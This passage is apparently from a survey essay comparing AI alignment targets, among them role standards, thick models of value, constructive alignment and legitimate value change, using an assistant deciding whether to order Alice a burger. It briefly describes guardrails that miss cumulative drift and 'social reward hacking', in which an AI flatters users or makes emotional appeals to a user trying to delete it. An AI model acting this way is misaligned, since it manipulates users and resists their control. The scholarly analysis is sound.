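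Gradual changes of preference are especially hard for a guardrail to catch if it checks one answer at a time. Suppose each of fifty replies raises the log-odds of a harmful change by 0.05, far below the threshold, and the effects add up. The probability of the change then rises from 1% to about 11%, although the guardrail has approved every reply. Because acceptable answers can add up to an unacceptable result, Bengio and colleagues set a second limit on the total added risk over a whole deployment. The designer has to choose this limit too. Their safety argument requires that an ideal predictor behind the guardrail would stay within it. Their mathematical bound does not establish this, so whoever deploys the system has to check it or assume it.

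## Alignment targets other than satisfying preferences

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives for evaluating an AI's actions, all based on some version of what the person wants. Other researchers see the difficulty of choosing a version as a reason to align AI with something else. We can compare their proposals using a milder form of Alice's case, in which she never told her assistant to refuse unhealthy food. In January she asked it to help her eat more healthily, and on a Friday in March she tells it to order a burger and fries. An AI that served her initial preferences would resist, and one that served her current preferences would place the order.

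### What a good assistant would do

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, argues that designers should look for fair principles that people with different moral beliefs could endorse on reflection. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, consider such moral targets hard to put into practice. They propose a narrower target, that an AI system should meet the standards appropriate to its social role, so a general-purpose assistant should behave as a good assistant would.

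Learning a reward function can still work when the system's task is narrow, such as buying groceries or planning a trip, because people usually know how to trade quality against cost in these cases. It works less well for an assistant that helps someone with everything for years, because the person's preferences may change. If they change through learning, the assistant can follow the later preferences, which are better informed. But preferences also change through drift, choice or adaptation to bad circumstances, and then the later ones may be no better informed than the earlier ones.

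To train language models, developers typically ask people which of two answers is more helpful, truthful or harmless, not which they would want for themselves. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reinterpret these judgments as data about a standard, which the reward model approximates. A developer could extend the method by asking people how well an assistant handled cases like Alice's.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest four features of a good assistant:

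- It does not assume that it knows what the person wants, or that a preference from one context applies in another.
- When a choice is hard, it helps the person make an informed decision without pretending to know which option is best.
- It respects the values behind the person's requests, which can take priority over the requests themselves, and lets those values change in acceptable ways.
- It respects other people, and may refuse to help harm them.

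An assistant with these features might remind Alice of her plan once, ask whether it still suits her, and order the burger if she still wants it. But the third feature could also justify resisting more, and the second could justify saying nothing.

Razeghi (2026) argues in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* that general principles rarely determine their own application. In a substantial share of preference-labelling data, the principles conflict or do not favour either answer. Two developers could therefore adopt the same standard and build assistants that treat Alice differently. A defender of such standards can reply that those for doctors and lawyers are just as general, and that the professions fill in the details through training, precedent and complaints. Razeghi gives similar practical advice, warning that auditors can miss failures if they check a model against a fixed collection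 of other texts, because much of its interpretation appears only in the answers it gives in use.

The choice of role matters too. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025) considers how far people will apply the norms of human relationships to AI systems in similar roles. Reminding the user about the plan would be part of a dietitian's job but rude from a waiter. The paper also notes that most AI systems mediate a relationship between the user and a company. A company that earns money on each delivery has a reason to prefer that its AI act as a waiter.

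### Values with more structure than a ranking

*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) takes up this critique of preferences and adds that current training methods leave the values that shape preferences unexamined. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) want AI systems and institutions to represent those values directly. A ranking can record that someone puts their career above their relationships, but not whether they do so out of ambition or under social pressure. Written principles can also be too loose. If a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam, a system told to be helpful could supply them, refuse, or explain the concepts, and any of these could count as helpful.

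Edelman and colleagues propose an alternative called "thick models of value." Such a model restricts the form a value can take but leaves its content open, much as grammar restricts the form of sentences. For example, it might exclude anything, such as wealth, that a person wants only as a means to something else. A new value might also count as an improvement only if it corrects an error or omission in the old one, which would give an AI a way to distinguish growth in a person's values from drift.

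The paper's main example is moral graph elicitation, a method by Oliver Klingefjord and others that defines a value as something a person pays attention to when making a meaningful choice. A language model interviews people about a difficult case, such as how ChatGPT should help a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. Some participants first gave an answer like "Don't do it, as it says in the Bible". On reflection, they said they would pay attention to whether the girl could consult mentors with more life experience. Participants then judge whether someone who moves from one value to another in that situation becomes wiser. These judgments form a graph, from which an algorithm picks the values the group considers wisest.

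In a representative sample of Americans, 89% agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value did not win. This is evidence that people accept the method, but not that the interviews uncovered values people already held. When an interviewer presses people for something deeper than a slogan, they may construct it on the spot. Edelman and colleagues themselves warn that in long conversations with an AI, it becomes hard to tell what users would say unprompted from suggestions they accept. They make this point against values recorded as free text, but it also applies to interviews by a language model. Their best defence is that the person can read a structured value and correct it.

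In January, the assistant would have asked Alice what she meant by eating healthily. Edelman and colleagues give a similar example, in which a user turns out to care about vitality and joy in physical activity more than about biomarkers. If Alice wanted to have energy and enjoy meals with her family, a burger with them on a Friday might fit that value, and the assistant would not have to choose between her January and March preferences. If she was worried about her blood pressure, the conflict would remain, but the assistant would have reason to mention the salt.

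Kanwal and Tran object that full-stack alignment is largely descriptive, because it specifies what coherent values would look like but offers no mechanism for training a system to respect them. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that thick models are still mostly theoretical, with few implementations.

### Limits on how an AI may change someone

Kanwal and Tran call their own proposal constructive alignment. It is less concerned with which of Alice's preferences the assistant satisfies than with how the assistant affects what she comes to want. Their model resembles the Dynamic Reward MDP but separates more of the causes:

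(x, θ, b at t+1) ~ P(· | x, θ, b, a, m at t).

Here x is the state of the world, θ contains the person's four layers of preference, b is their beliefs about the world, and a is the AI's action. The interaction structure, m, covers how the system presents information and requests input. Designers and institutions choose m, while the AI's learned policy determines a.

The AI tries to increase its estimate of the person's well-being over the whole history, but it may only use policies that satisfy five conditions.

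| Condition | What it requires | A possible measure |
|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Immediate wants, goals, identity and values do not conflict too much over time | How differently each layer would have the person act |
| Reflective endorsement | The person does not much regret the history when looking back | Dissatisfaction as judged by the final θ |
| Bounded influence | Preferences stay close to where a baseline policy would have left them | Distance between the average θ under each policy, at every step and in total |
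| Epistemic integrity | Factual errors that influence preferences do not grow on average | Accuracy scores for the person's beliefs |
| Empowerment under uncertainty | The less the AI knows about what the person wants, the more it keeps their options open | How much the person's actions affect what can happen next |

The model separates beliefs from preferences, so it can treat Bob and Diana differently. Suppose Bob gives a false conspiracy theory a probability of 5% before the AI shows him videos about it, and 90% afterwards. His squared error rises from 0.0025 to 0.81, so epistemic integrity rules out the videos no matter how content he becomes. Diana can start exercising without believing anything false, so epistemic integrity need not rule out that change.

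An AI can also change people without deceiving them, for example by showing them only true stories about crime. Bounded influence is meant to limit such effects, but Kanwal and Tran's formula has two weaknesses. First, it adds the distance from the baseline again at every step. If the assistant raises the weight Alice gives to health by 0.05 and it stays there, the assistant reaches a total limit of 1 in 20 weeks, although her preferences moved only once. Second, the formula compares averages. If a policy is equally likely to move someone's weight from 0.5 to 0.2 or to 0.8, the average stays at 0.5 and the measured influence is zero. A designer could avoid the second problem by comparing whole distributions, as Carroll and colleagues do when they define influence.

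The assistant could probably order Alice's burger under these conditions, since one meal changes little. The conditions matter more for m, such as whether the app shows her pictures of burgers every Friday evening or makes last week's order the default. A single order is also weak evidence about her goals, so the assistant should not delete her meal plan.

Kanwal and Tran leave open the limits, the distance measure and the baseline, which determine what the AI may do. They suggest that the baseline might be minimal intervention in some settings and a human tutor in education. They also concede that a baseline without intervention is inadequate when someone's existing course involves addiction or discrimination. They argue that designers make such choices anyway, usually implicitly, and that stating them lets other people dispute them. That is an advantage, but until someone specifies these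 choices, constructive alignment describes the form of a target more than the target itself.

### Relationships and self-determined change

A user who has become attached to an assistant may give it misleading evidence of success. For example, if Alice wants to please her assistant, she might order salads through it and buy her burgers elsewhere. Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025), in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, argue that designers should evaluate an AI by its effects within the relationship it forms with a user. They are particularly concerned about social reward hacking, in which an AI uses social cues to shape a user's preferences and perceptions in ways that earn it short-term rewards, such as longer conversations or better ratings, at the expense of the user's long-term well-being. An AI can do this by flattering a user, or by making emotional appeals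 to a user who wants to delete it.

They would track three basic psychological needs instead of preferences: competence, autonomy and relatedness. For Alice, that means asking whether she is getting better at feeding herself well, whether she still makes her own decisions, and whether she still eats with her friends. Researchers would have to study real users over time, since a single conversation reveals little about these needs. The month-long experiment with relationship-seeking chatbots shows that such studies are possible.

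Kirk and colleagues think that an assistant may sometimes challenge what a user wants now for the sake of long-term growth. It could make unhelpful choices slightly less convenient, or offer evidence and arguments if the user seeks them. Alice did seek them in January, but the designer hoped to avoid having to decide whether that request still covers a Friday in March. The three needs can also conflict, since friction that builds competence may reduce autonomy. Kirk and colleagues concede that legitimate changes of preference are still hard to distinguish from undue influence in practice. Still, researchers would not need to work out people's true preferences to detect that an assistant leaves them less capable or more isolated.

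In the essay series *The Value Change Problem*, Ammann (2023) tries to draw the distinction that Kirk and colleagues find difficult. Ammann argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. Legitimacy depends on how the change happens, not on whether the new value is good. In one example, Daniel finds jazz dull but suspects he is missing something, so he listens attentively for weeks until he loves it. Elsa comes to love jazz because she joins a cult that venerates it and uses drugs and psychological pressure on its members. Both end up with the same value, but Daniel directed the process and could have stopped at any time.

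Ammann therefore proposes self-determination as the main test, including whether the person can slow, stop or redirect the change. Some cases are unclear. Finley had no interest in jazz until a recommender filled their feed with it, and became obsessed within weeks. Nobody coerced Finley, but Finley did not seek the change either, and the recommender served its company's interests.

By this test, the assistant needs to know how Alice came to want the burger. If she read about nutrition and decided her plan was too strict, an assistant that kept resisting would be obstructing a legitimate change. If late-night notifications from a delivery app wore her down and she could not turn them off, the change would be less legitimate. The order would look the same in both cases, so the assistant would have to ask her or know what else had influenced her.

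One objection is that people sometimes have good reason to choose a process they cannot stop halfway, such as a strict residential programme for addiction. A defender of the test can accept that it excludes a few good changes, because an AI allowed to make irreversible changes for people's own good could do far more harm. A harder problem is that Elsa may be free to leave the cult once she no longer wants to. An observer would have to test her freedom while she still had doubts, or work out what she would have done without the pressure.

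### Choices and opportunities without a true preference

Two proposals from economics avoid asking what Alice really wants. The first, from Bernheim and Rangel's *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2009), ranks one option above another only if people never choose the second when the first is available. This must hold under every ancillary condition the analyst accepts. An ancillary condition is a feature, such as the wording or the time of choice, that may affect what a person picks but that the analyst does not treat as part of the outcome.

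This relation cannot form a cycle, even if the person's choices do. Suppose salad counted as better than a burger, a burger better than pizza, and pizza better than salad. If Alice were offered all three, she could not choose any of them, because a better option would always be available. But she has to choose something, so at least one of the three rankings must be false.

If Alice picks a salad on Sunday for the following Friday, and then picks a burger on Friday evening, the criterion ranks neither meal above the other. But if she would take a fresh burger over a stale one on both days, the criterion rules out ordering the stale one. The assistant would measure this by observing her choices under many conditions, without estimating any θ.

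The more conditions the analyst accepts, the fewer rankings remain, so someone has to decide which choices to exclude. Edelman and colleagues object that this decision depends on judgments about human flourishing that cannot be derived from choices alone. Bernheim excludes choices based on a misunderstanding, which an analyst can often check for without deciding which option is better. This gives a reason to exclude Alice's choice if she thinks the fries are unsalted, but not if she knows what is in the meal and is simply hungry.

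Robert Sugden, a critic of the inner rational agent, argues in *The Community of Advantage* (2018) that people have an interest in being able to get whatever they turn out to want, whether or not their wants are consistent. Under his standard of opportunity, a set of options is at least as good for someone as any smaller set it contains, so the assistant should order the burger and keep the salads just as easy to get. It would need to know what Alice can obtain and at what price, but not what she prefers.

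The obvious objection is that the original Alice asked for fewer options. *Do people really want to be nudged towards healthy lifestyles?* (Sugden, 2017) questions the evidence that people generally regard choices like her burger as failures of self-control. But even if Sugden is right about most people, an assistant that ignored Alice's explicit request would be imposing his view of her choices on her.

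The standard also gives little guidance about influence. After the recommender has turned Bob into a conspiracy theorist, he can still watch anything he likes, so his opportunities have not shrunk. An assistant that can show Alice only ten restaurants also cannot use the standard to compare two different lists of ten, because neither list contains the other. To choose between them, it would have to predict what Alice might want.

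### Inference one level up

A defender of preference inference can accept many of these criticisms and still ask how an AI would learn the new targets. *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* (2025) states that value alignment entails value inference, which means identifying values and estimating their importance from observations. Kanwal and Tran likewise treat preferences, beliefs and well-being as unobserved quantities that an AI must infer from behaviour, feedback and language. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call human judgments data for learning a standard. If a standard is something hidden that causes people's judgments, it is a latent variable and has the same problems as θ.

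Suppose a developer asks people how Alice's assistant should behave. When asked whether it should respect her choice, 70% say it should order the burger (log-odds 0.85), compared with 40% when asked whether it should help her break her commitment (log-odds −0.41). As with the bets, a bias term for each wording would make both figures fit any underlying standard, so the developer can't tell from them whether people think a good assistant orders the burger.

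Standards for good assistance can also drift. If people get used to assistants that never object, they may come to see any reminder as rude. A developer who retrains on these new judgments would then get an even more compliant assistant. This is the same influence problem, but the AI has changed a shared view of good assistance rather than one user's taste in food.

| Target | What someone must still infer | How framing or drift could affect it |
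|---|---|---|
| Role standards | What people think a good assistant does | People judge by what they are used to |
| Thick models of value | What a person attends to in meaningful choices | The interviewer's questions suggest the value |
| Constructive alignment | Preferences, beliefs, well-being, and the course of all three under a baseline | Years of earlier use have shaped the baseline |
| Socioaffective alignment | Whether the relationship meets basic needs | Attached users report that it does |
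| Legitimate change | Whether the person directed the change | People reinterpret how they came to change |
| Choice-based welfare | Choices under conditions that nobody has observed | Old choices may not predict new ones |
| Opportunity | Which options the person knows about and can use | The display hides some options in practice |

The defender's reply is strongest against proposals that treat values as deeper facts that better questioning would uncover. It does not show that moving from preferences to a higher-level target achieves nothing. People other than its users can judge whether an assistant is good. If these judges have never dealt with Alice's assistant, it cannot get better ratings from them by changing what she wants. It could if Alice rated it herself, because she would be both the judge and the person it influences.

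The defender could also treat a role standard as a trajectory objective U(ξ), which a designer can always convert into a fixed reward. But a good assistant may need to treat some options as incomparable. Taylor may have no preference between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher, and may still have none if the teaching job pays $100 more. If U scored the two careers equally and counted money at all, the extra $100 would make teaching score higher. A standard that requires the assistant to leave such a choice to Taylor is a rule about how to help, and no ranking of the two careers expresses it.

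Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also want the people affected by an AI system to negotiate its standards. An agreement exists only once people reach it, so it does not matter that they construct it. The AI would still have to interpret the agreement, as a court interprets a contract, and whoever drafts the questions for the negotiation could influence the result. But the parties could read the draft, object to its wording and reopen the agreement later, whereas Alice cannot do any of this with a θ that an assistant has inferred from her lunches.
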